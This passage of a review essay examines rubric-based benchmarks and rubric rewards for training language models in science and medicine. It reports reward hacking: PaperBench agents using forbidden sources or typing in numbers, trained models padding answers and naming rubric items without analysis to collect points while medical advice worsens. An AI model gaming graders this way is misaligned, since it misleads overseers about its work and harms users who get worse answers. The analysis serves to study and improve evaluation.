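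The grader, again GPT-4.1-mini, gave a mean rating only 0.11 points out of 4 away from the experts', but it rated criteria as completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts. The true failure rates for citations and limitations are therefore probably even higher than reported. Using the coverage ratings helped GPT-4.1-mini a little in choosing the better of two answers, raising its agreement with the experts' choice from 71% to 74%. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time.

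Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *ProfBench* and paid experts to write the criteria. The benchmark has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and each asks for a report that a professional might request from a junior colleague. The 38 annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and could not use language models at any stage. They wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task, about 31 on average, and weighted them from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical). Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point, so even professionals with a clear brief often write criteria that need revision.

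Length made less difference on this benchmark. GPT-5's score fell by 3.0 points when its answers were 30.7% shorter than usual and rose by 1.1 when they were 32.4% longer. Wang, Jung and colleagues call the effect minimal. But these changes in length were much smaller than the fivefold increase in *ResearchQA*, so the two results don't really conflict. Formatting can't add much to the score either, because only 3% of the criteria concern style.

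More surprisingly, Wang, Jung and colleagues found that model graders matched human annotators' verdicts better in physics than in chemistry. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" and runs here from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model overall, scored 87.3 in physics but only 70.2 in chemistry, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 90.2 and 68.2. When two more experts regraded 1,127 of the verdicts, the humans agreed almost perfectly, so vaguely worded criteria probably don't explain the gap. A chemistry score from a model grader is therefore less trustworthy than a physics score, even within the same benchmark.

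GPT-5 had the highest overall score on ProfBench in 2025, with 49.3% in physics and 70.6% in chemistry. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria and experts revised them. Its 275 tasks in engineering and applied science have an average of 19 criteria each. GPT-5.4 scored 42.84% on science and engineering and 84.65% on finance. The criteria differ from ProfBench's, so comparing the scores can't show whether models have improved.

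### Research reports and plans

Long reports have many acceptable forms, and the facts they rely on can change while a benchmark is in use. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), from the company Scale AI, has more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for such reports, covering factual grounding, reasoning and clarity. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or roughly an hour per criterion. The leading systems of late 2025, including Google's and OpenAI's deep research products, met under 68% of the criteria on average. They failed mostly by missing context that the request only implied or by reasoning poorly about the material they had found, and adding sources alone would not fix either problem.

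A research plan is harder to grade because nobody has carried it out yet. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) derived its rubrics from published papers. One language model read a paper, described its research problem, and drafted 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model kept the best ten. The instructions excluded criteria about specific numerical results, since no planner could predict them.

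This method can turn one team's choices into requirements for every plan. One sample goal is to find a fully automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. A criterion that requires full automation is therefore fair. But another criterion requires a trial-and-error approach that imitates how people learn to use tools, which is not part of the goal. A plan that improved the documentation by studying logs of past use would fail this criterion even if it worked. Machine learning experts approved 84% of the extracted criteria, which leaves about one or two doubtful ones in a rubric of ten.

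To avoid rewarding plans that merely mention a topic, the grader finds the part of the plan relevant to each criterion and checks it against seven general guidelines. These require, for example, a specific solution, a justified rationale and no overlooked flaws. The plan meets the criterion only if that part satisfies all seven guidelines, which is called conjunctive scoring. The final score is the share of the ten criteria that the plan meets.

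The obvious way for a plan to earn points without substance is to include a section that merely sounds plausible. One criterion in the sample requires "mechanisms to ensure diversity in exploration", and a plan could include a paragraph under that heading with little content. The guideline on specific solutions should catch the emptiest versions, but a detailed paragraph can still describe something that would fail in the laboratory. Goel and colleagues observed a related effect in early experiments. Training made the plans much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and because model graders tend to favour length. In response, they put no limit on the length of the model's reasoning but penalized any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit.

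The grader in training was a frozen copy of the model itself, Qwen3-30B, as it stood before training. It could see the rubric, and the model writing the plan could not. This makes grading easier than planning, but a model might still learn to exploit the weaknesses of its own earlier version. The team therefore had a jury of stronger models grade plans in medicine and in newly published research from other fields. The jury found relative gains of 12% to 22%, so the improvement was not confined to the weak grader. (A 12% relative gain would be a rise from, say, 50 to 56.)

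The jury used the same rubrics, however, so it could not detect a fault in the criteria. Better evidence on the criteria comes from a study in which machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing whole plans and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals. This is encouraging for machine learning, but no experts made an equivalent comparison of the medical plans. The experts also judged the plans only as written, so their preference doesn't show that the plans would work.

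### Replications and rubric trees

Replication has a known outcome, the published result, but it is difficult because it takes many steps. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. An agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and has to rebuild its experiments from scratch. The PaperBench team wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors over several weeks, and the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total.

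A list of that size would be unmanageable, so each rubric is a tree. The top item is that the submission reproduces the paper's main contributions. It branches into the separate contributions, which branch again until an expert could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The grader marks only the items at the ends of the branches (leaves) as met or not met. Every other item's score is the weighted average of the scores of the items directly below it.

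Suppose a paper has two experiments, weighted 3 and 1. Each has three leaves: the code is correct (weight 1), the code runs (weight 1) and the result matches the paper (weight 2). A submission runs correct code for both experiments but matches only the second result. The first experiment scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50 and the second scores 1.00, so the submission scores (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00)/4 = 0.625.

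A tree avoids one weakness of the flat medical rubrics, where each minor criterion reduces the share of the score given to the vital ones. If the author splits the second experiment's code into 50 leaves, that experiment still counts for a quarter of the score. The score still depends on the weights between and within branches. In this example, a submission that matched neither result would score 0.50 for code that runs.

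The real benchmark uses the same three leaf types as the example. Starace and colleagues included the code and execution leaves to give partial credit, since few submissions match the results. Before grading, they run each submission on a fresh machine, which helps separate real output from numbers the agent typed in. They also search the agents' logs for forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code. They found 10 violations in 646 runs and set those scores to 0.

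The surface feature here is code that looks right. A grader can find every component that the criterion names in a tidy implementation and miss the bug that stops it from working. A version of the benchmark that grades only the code, without running it, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on the code-only version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.48. Some of the gap arises because writing correct code is easier than matching a paper's results, so not all of it is credit for faulty code. But a good code score is a poor predictor of whether the replication succeeded.

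**Testing the grader.** A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so the benchmark depends on a model grader. To test it, Starace and colleagues took partial replications of five papers and graded every leaf by hand. They then compared the verdicts of several models with their own:

| Grader | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
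| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its grader. Its F1 of 0.83 was within 0.01 of the best grader's, at less than a tenth of the cost. That score is good for this task, but it still means many wrong verdicts across thousands of individual criteria. The errors will largely cancel in the total if they fall randomly in both directions, but not if the grader tends to credit neat code that doesn't work.

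The test also used replications that people had built from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues leave submissions designed to fool the grader to future work, so the 0.83 applies to honest attempts and may not hold for a model trained on the grader's scores.

In April 2025, the best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. Both models are now several generations old.

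### Smaller research tasks with a pass mark

The tasks in OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark are smaller than a full replication. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research track with 60 public questions, split equally between physics, chemistry and biology. Each represents a problem that would take a PhD-level researcher at least three to five hours. The 45 contributors were doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors, and at least two other experts reviewed each question. Every rubric adds up to 10 points, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least 7.

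The pass mark limits how much an answer can gain from easy points, but it doesn't make any criterion compulsory. In the sample chemistry rubric, a correct explanation earns a full point and a weaker version can earn half a point. One half-point description begins "Mentions limitations of traditional methods". In a rubric of ten such items, an answer that mentioned all ten without properly explaining any would get 5 points and fail. An answer that explained four properly and only mentioned the other six would get 4 + 3 = 7 and pass.

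The physics rubric awards 1 easier point for considering only the first two harmonics of a plasma wave, which the question tells the solver to do. Most of the other criteria require a particular equation, which a model can't supply from general knowledge of the field. Naming a concept therefore earns more points in the chemistry sample than in the physics one. Wang, Lin and colleagues require that model and human judgements using a rubric don't differ meaningfully. This checks whether they agree on the points, but doesn't measure how many points come from mere mentions. They also acknowledge that the rubrics are less objective than checking a single number.

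In the January 2026 results, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 each passed 25% of the research questions, with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the benchmark's olympiad track, which has short answers that a grader can compare with a key. The team discarded or changed questions on which OpenAI's models did well, so the scores may understate those models relative to competitors.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, uses a stricter rule. Its internal benchmark has 97 scientific workflows, in fields from materials science to medical imaging, and a submission passes a task only if it meets every requirement. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Under this rule, a polished write-up can't compensate for a missing file or a wrong calculation. However, a submission with one small omission gets the same result as an empty one, and a single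 faulty requirement can cause sound work to fail.

All the replication and research tasks above depend on someone knowing roughly what a good result looks like. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) makes this point about FrontierScience and similar benchmarks, so it uses open problems whose final answers nobody knows. A rubric for such a problem has to judge how the work was done, since it can't award points for the right equation. The shared criteria in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) do this for complete physics projects. They cover reward hacking, invented content, validation of results and the use of evidence, while experts write separate criteria for the physics of each task. The shared criteria would still apply if the result were unknown, but a model could learn to write a convincing validation section without validating anything.

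## Criteria written by language models

Language models now draft criteria because experts' time is expensive. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of rubrics for grading clinical notes. Clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each.

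The difference in cost matters most in training, which needs far more rubrics than a benchmark does. Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics for 20,166 medical questions and 20,625 scientific ones. At the clinicians' rate, the medical rubrics alone would have cost nearly $600,000.

### Starting from a reference answer

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the scientific ones, giving the model each question and a reference answer from an existing dataset. They instructed the models to write 7 to 20 criteria, each a single sentence that a non-expert can check without looking anything up. The models also sorted the criteria into four levels: essential (weight 5), important (3 or 4), optional (1 or 2) and pitfall (−1 or −2, for common mistakes). For the weighted sum used in training, the researchers replaced these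 numbers with fixed weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. The average rubric has only 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

Some reference answers contain little that a model can turn into criteria. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent. Only one of the seven criteria o3-mini wrote checks this, and it is worth 5 of the 24 positive points. The others come from the question or from o3-mini's own knowledge. One, worth 4 points, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers".

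Pitfalls seem to be the hardest criteria for language models to write. One pitfall in a sample medical rubric begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If meeting this criterion counts as +0.9, a literal grader will reward an answer for leaving out the warning. Gunjal and colleagues describe their pitfalls as positively worded, so they may have rephrased this one before training. When they removed all pitfalls, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, and they suggest that models may be poor at predicting which mistakes matter.

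### What the reported gains show

Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their main baseline was the same model trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave each answer without a rubric or a reference answer. The best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions (both figures are relative gains). That method used a single overall rating instead of the weighted sum, so the gains are not evidence that adding up points for each criterion works better.

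The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but in one way more convincing, because a multiple-choice score doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the final test, so the trained model may have partly learned to write answers that this grader scores highly.

The choice of baseline also matters. When the grader saw the reference answer but no rubric, the resulting model did almost as well as the rubric-trained one. Much of the 31% may therefore come from having a reference answer at all. A second experiment, which used HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, makes it easier to separate the two effects:

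| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', even though the test used physicians' criteria. This is the best evidence for using generated rubrics in training. But rubrics generated without a reference answer led reference-based ratings by only 0.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues call that lead significant, though a setup that seems much the same as the one in the last row scored 37.2% in another of their experiments, so differences of a point or so probably mean little.

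The choice of model to write the rubrics made a fairly small difference. Without reference answers, training on GPT-4o's rubrics gave 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini's and 31.9% for those of the small Qwen-7B-Instruct. Fitting the criteria to the question mattered more. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that physicians' criteria for a specific question were better than broader ones at picking out the human-written answer.

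None of these scores shows that the individual criteria were medically correct. A rubric with several bad criteria can still improve a weak model on average, as long as the rest of the rubric rewards better answers.

### From coarse to fine

*RubricHub* (2026) tries to make generated criteria more demanding in three stages. It drafts criteria using written principles, combines criteria from several models, and then makes them harder so that they can separate good answers from very good ones. The resulting dataset has about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and medicine and science each make up 27.1% of it.

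RubricHub's medical rubrics have more than 30 criteria on average, nearly three times as many as a typical HealthBench rubric, so a vital criterion needs a larger weight to count for as much as it would in a shorter rubric. The scores clearly separate models of different sizes, which is useful for ranking, but larger models could also score higher because they write more. Researchers have since found failures when training on RubricHub's criteria.

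### From answers that physicians ranked

Physicians can often tell which of two answers is better more quickly than they can write a rubric. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, used this to build rubrics for 7,034 medical questions from real users:

1. Three physicians independently choose the better of two answers, and the majority decides.
2. GPT-5.1 reads the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, then drafts 7 to 20 criteria.
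3. One physician marks criteria that are wrong or unclear and points out anything missing.
4. A second physician checks the changes. If the two disagree, the rubric goes through another round.

All three physicians agreed on only 55.2% of the pairs, so many rubrics are based on disputed preferences. The model also has to infer why the physicians chose an answer. If the preferred answer gives the right advice and has a neat table, their vote doesn't show whether the table influenced them.

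About three quarters of the rubrics passed after one round, and none needed more than three rounds. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per rubric. If the 632 hours include the three preference votes, physicians spent about five and a half minutes on each rubric, divided among at least five tasks. About a minute per task seems short for checking a list of up to 20 medical criteria, so some errors in the drafts may well have survived.

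Lyu and colleagues also summarized the recurring patterns in the finished rubrics as 119 principles, such as stating when and where to seek emergency care. For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the urgency, the uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. It then turns the matching principles into criteria, which no physician reviews. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each kind of rubric. The last two columns below are from LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

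| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Criteria based on principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

Compared with the unrevised drafts, the physicians' revisions raised the HealthBench score by 4.1 points and the reasoning score by 6.9, but lowered the safety score by 3.6, although Lyu and colleagues say the revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. Using the principles kept the HealthBench gain at a much lower cost per question, and adding 16,872 more questions with rubrics of this kind raised the score to 52.9.

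### Drafts that experts vote on or rewrite

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a longer automatic procedure before involving experts. The benchmark has 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria, most of which describe questions a doctor should ask.

For each patient, the system retrieves relevant facts from a database based on clinical guidelines. One model proposes several lists of criteria, and another scores them for relevance, coverage, overlap, clarity and agreement with the evidence. A separate check rejects any list that leaves out warning signs required by the guidelines. Rejected lists go back for revision with specific feedback.

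Three experts then vote independently on whether to keep each remaining criterion. The team keeps those with at least two votes in favor, then merges duplicates and makes the changes the experts suggested. Voting is a good way to remove bad criteria, but it can't add criteria the model never proposed. The guideline check may catch some of these omissions. ClinAlign addresses them more directly by asking the reviewing physician what is missing.

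*Xpertbench* gives experts more control and does not use a vote. An expert writes a task and a reference answer, and a model drafts a rubric from them. The same expert or another then turns the draft into the final criteria and weights each from 1 to 10. At least one more expert reviews the result line by line, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. Only 75 of the 1,346 tasks concern healthcare, so the benchmark offers little evidence about medical rubrics.

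### The gap in RubricBench

For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses when it judges answers by its own criteria instead of human-written ones. The model was asked to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction alone, and with a rubric written by humans. Guessing would be right about half the time.

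| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The models were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, so they could apparently apply good criteria that they couldn't come up with themselves. Using more computation to sample 32 rubrics instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%. With just two human criteria per question, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%.

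In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The generated rubric omits this requirement and checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. A medical rubric with the same fault would penalize a model for asking about a child's weight before giving a dose.

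Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria with the human ones. Five rubric-writing methods recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria, while 54.1% to 76.2% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The low recovery rate is the more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues call the share of unmatched criteria a hallucination rate, which seems too harsh because a sensible extra criterion also counts as a hallucination. Human rubrics mostly have four to six essential criteria, while three of the five methods write 13 or more.

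The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over directly to medicine. RubricBench has no medical category, and the team chose pairs for their difficulty, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why some models did worse than chance without a rubric. The benchmark tests how well criteria keep surface features from influencing grades, rather than how the criteria perform on ordinary questions.

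### Agreement across 823 clinical encounters

Shah and colleagues report more favourable results from a study of Hyperscribe, a system that turns recorded consultations into notes in a patient's chart. Two clinicians each wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases, and o3 wrote a third from the same transcript and patient records. Seven versions of Hyperscribe each produced ten notes per case. A grading model scored the notes with each rubric, and the scores gave three rankings.

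Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table gives the median for each version.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians | Clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 0.51 | 0.36 |
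| 3. Structured parameters | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Section-based detection | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer models | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Model switching to cut costs | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics clearly less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. In the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' did with each other, or slightly better.

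Shah and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, the notes improved. Their median score rose from about 84% to 95%, which left fewer differences to rank and made agreement harder for everyone. Second, o3's rubrics became better at ranking notes, since their agreement with the clinicians' rubrics rose slightly even though the improvement in the notes should have lowered it.

The first reason, lower agreement between clinicians, accounts for about two thirds of the change if one averages the medians before and after the newer models arrived. The second reason is puzzling, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and apparently the same rubrics were used for all seven versions. If so, the rubrics can't have improved. More likely, the newer notes differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to capture better.

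The comparison is also indirect, because clinicians did not rank the ten notes themselves. Each of their rubrics had at least scored the note that the clinician who wrote it considered best above the worst one in all three grading runs. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians wrote passed this test, and o3's rubrics didn't have to. Every rubric also had to include one criterion about completeness and one about avoiding repetition, which builds in some agreement because the clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria.

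The results support using cheap rubrics to detect when an update makes a documentation system worse. They provide little evidence about medical advice, since a note can accurately record a poor treatment decision. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study, and the study included no other group's system.

### Preferences inherited from the reference answer

A reference answer is one of many good answers, but a language model that writes criteria from it can't always distinguish its essential parts from its incidental ones. The model may require a particular dose, an opening summary or a closing disclaimer just because the reference has one. Other correct answers then lose points for being different, and a model trained on these criteria learns to copy the reference's incidental features.

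The question in the medical sample from *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe acidosis. The reference answer gives a calculated total deficit of 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts) and recommends about 150 mEq as a cautious first step, but includes no derivation for the second number. GPT-4o made "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion worth 5 of the 22 positive points, so an answer that justified a different partial dose would lose all 5. Another 3 points are for including the patient's weight and blood values, which can be copied from the question.

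The instructions for writing rubrics can also introduce surface preferences. Those for medical rubrics suggest one criterion for stating "The final answer is (B)" and another for putting the explanation before the answer. These criteria reward presentation, though they may be reasonable for exam questions. Removing the reference answer would not solve the whole problem, because the models in RubricBench wrote rubrics without one and those rubrics still sometimes rewarded form over substance.

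Gunjal and colleagues tested how well graders recognize the better answer by comparing physician-approved HealthBench answers with versions that o3 had made worse. Graders chose correctly more often when the rubric came from a reference answer. This can't settle whether a reference answer makes a rubric better, because the reference was presumably the same physician-approved answer, and a rubric drawn from an answer will naturally favour it over an altered copy. Some of the alterations also removed disclaimers or disrupted the structure, so a rubric that rewarded those features would do well on this test.

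Reference answers still seem to help on balance, since they raised the HealthBench score from 32.0% to 35.9% in the training experiment. But the gain could come from useful medical facts in the references or from habits the criteria inherited from them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A cleaner experiment would give the model two references with the same medical content but different lengths and formatting, then check whether the criteria changed.

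## How additive scoring lets easy items make up for a missed decision

Answers A and B in the feverish baby example tie at 10/20, although only A tells the parent to have the baby examined today. B makes up the missed points with its questions, advice on fluids and list of warning signs.

Conjunctive scoring separates the two answers because it gives credit for a group of criteria only if an answer meets all of them. In the baby rubric, same-day assessment (10 points) and not recommending aspirin (8) can form a decision group worth 18 points, and the other three criteria a supporting group worth 10. The table compares this with the avoidance formula, which also rewards not recommending aspirin but counts each criterion separately.

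| Answer | Decision group (18) | Supporting group (10) | Conjunctive score | Avoidance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | not met | 18/28 | 18/28 |
| B | not met | met | 10/28 | 18/28 |
| B with aspirin | not met | met | 10/28 | 10/28 |
| A with aspirin | not met | not met | 0/28 | 10/28 |

A now scores 0.64 and B 0.36. B loses the 8 points for avoiding aspirin, which count only if the answer also recommends having the baby examined. A drawback of the grouping is that B would score the same whether or not it recommended aspirin, because its decision group has already failed. B also keeps all its supporting points, since the formula still adds the two groups.

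### Why training favours cheap points

The arithmetic behind the tie also creates an incentive in training. Under additive scoring, the expected reward is the sum of each criterion's share of the total weight multiplied by the probability that the model meets it. So meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains. A model can remind a parent about fluids in one stock sentence, but working out which babies need to be seen today takes clinical judgement that a small model may not have. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that training will therefore favour the easy criteria. This argument is about what the reward encourages and doesn't prove what a given training run will do.

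Conjunctive scoring changes the rate. If the criteria in a group are independent, making one of them more likely raises the expected reward at this rate:

**group's share of the total weight × probability that every other criterion in the group holds**

Suppose the rubric's author moves the fluids criterion into the decision group, which is then worth 21 of 28 points. A model never recommends aspirin, but advises same-day assessment in only one answer out of ten. If it goes from never mentioning fluids to always mentioning them, its average score rises by 3/28, or about 0.11, under the avoidance formula, and by 21/28 × 0.1, or 0.075, under conjunctive scoring. If the model already advised assessment in nine answers out of ten, the conjunctive gain would be 0.675, because the easy item adds points only in answers that also meet the hard one.

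This would be a bad grouping medically, because an answer that sent the baby to a doctor without mentioning fluids would get no credit for that decision. A group should contain only criteria that a clinician would not let substitute for one another.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers used an additive score to train Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, then scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the model's score on the criteria written for each conversation, and it is close to what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria include whether an emergency referral is clear.

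The smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5 on appropriateness. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it on 300 conversations, most of the decline came early. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps and ended at 23.8.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The first is that a referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second is that the answer should ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after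 2,165 characters. The missed decision is sometimes in the answer, but too late or too unclear to be useful.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, not clinicians. On HealthBench's physician verdicts, its agreement with individual physicians was 0.62 (an average of F1 scores), compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The same reversal appeared with other graders, but its size varied. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points under DeepSeek but only 8.2 under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. Under GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4.

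The researchers also had DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compare whole answers without seeing any criteria. In medicine, the untrained model won 65.7% of the decided comparisons with DeepSeek as judge and 93.6% with GPT-5.6-luna. In science, the judges disagreed, with the untrained model winning 1.2% with DeepSeek and 90.3% with GPT-5.6-luna. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek seems to have favored the extra content despite the added length. The evidence that answers got worse is therefore much stronger in medicine than in science.

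### What the additive reward paid for

The researchers also checked the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item from the rubric without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are too small to distinguish from noise.

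An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one more item and score higher. Dropping the advice probably lowers the score so little because even a vital criterion is only one of 20 to 30. Naming only the general topic did not raise the score (−0.4), so gaining points required specific terms but no reasoning about them.

### Length, weights and other explanations

Longer answers do not fully explain the fall. When the researchers halved the maximum answer length in training, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Length still matters to the reader, and some of the physicians' criteria penalize long answers, but a shorter answer can be just as badly focused.

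Heavier weights for critical criteria did not help either. The researchers tripled the weights of criteria tagged as critical, zeroed the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave negative weights to criteria that required needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights. A larger weight would have separated Answers A and B, but a model can still collect every easy point as well.

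Weights can also fail to have their intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a grader scores criteria on a scale, the gap between its scores for met and unmet criteria can differ from one criterion to the next. Two criteria with equal weights then contribute unequally to the total. Converting the scores to yes-or-no verdicts avoids this but produces many ties.

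Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. Mild penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9 and reduced coverage. A strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by stopping the model from learning, since coverage was only 28.4 and the answers were nearly as short as before training.

Appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset, RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Coverage was about the same as with the best reward they tried, though the model lost 5.7 points on the MedQA exam. The rise in appropriateness makes it unlikely that the medical questions or criteria alone caused the earlier fall. The problem appears when a model optimizes the additive score directly over hundreds of steps.

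### Grouping the criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a clause naming something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The grader gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria.

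In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, or doesn't say to avoid food and drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | Lists only harmless causes, or states a definite diagnosis |
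| Expected tests | 36 | Omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or lacks a closing safety summary |

An answer that misses the emergency but satisfies the other groups still earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. Meeting easy criteria can no longer make up for missing hard ones within a group, but points from one group can still make up for points lost in another. Under the failure clauses, an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital gets nothing for recognizing the emergency if it doesn't mention food and drink. Requiring a closing summary also makes credit depend on a surface feature.

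The researchers also trained a model on the original criteria, unchanged but in the same all-or-nothing groups, to separate the effect of grouping from that of rewriting. In another version, the grader saw the full list of criteria and gave one overall rating.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
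| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. The first result is the best evidence that how a rubric combines its criteria matters, because the criteria stayed the same. But every trained model in the table is still far below the untrained one. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, so training evidently still rewarded adding material.

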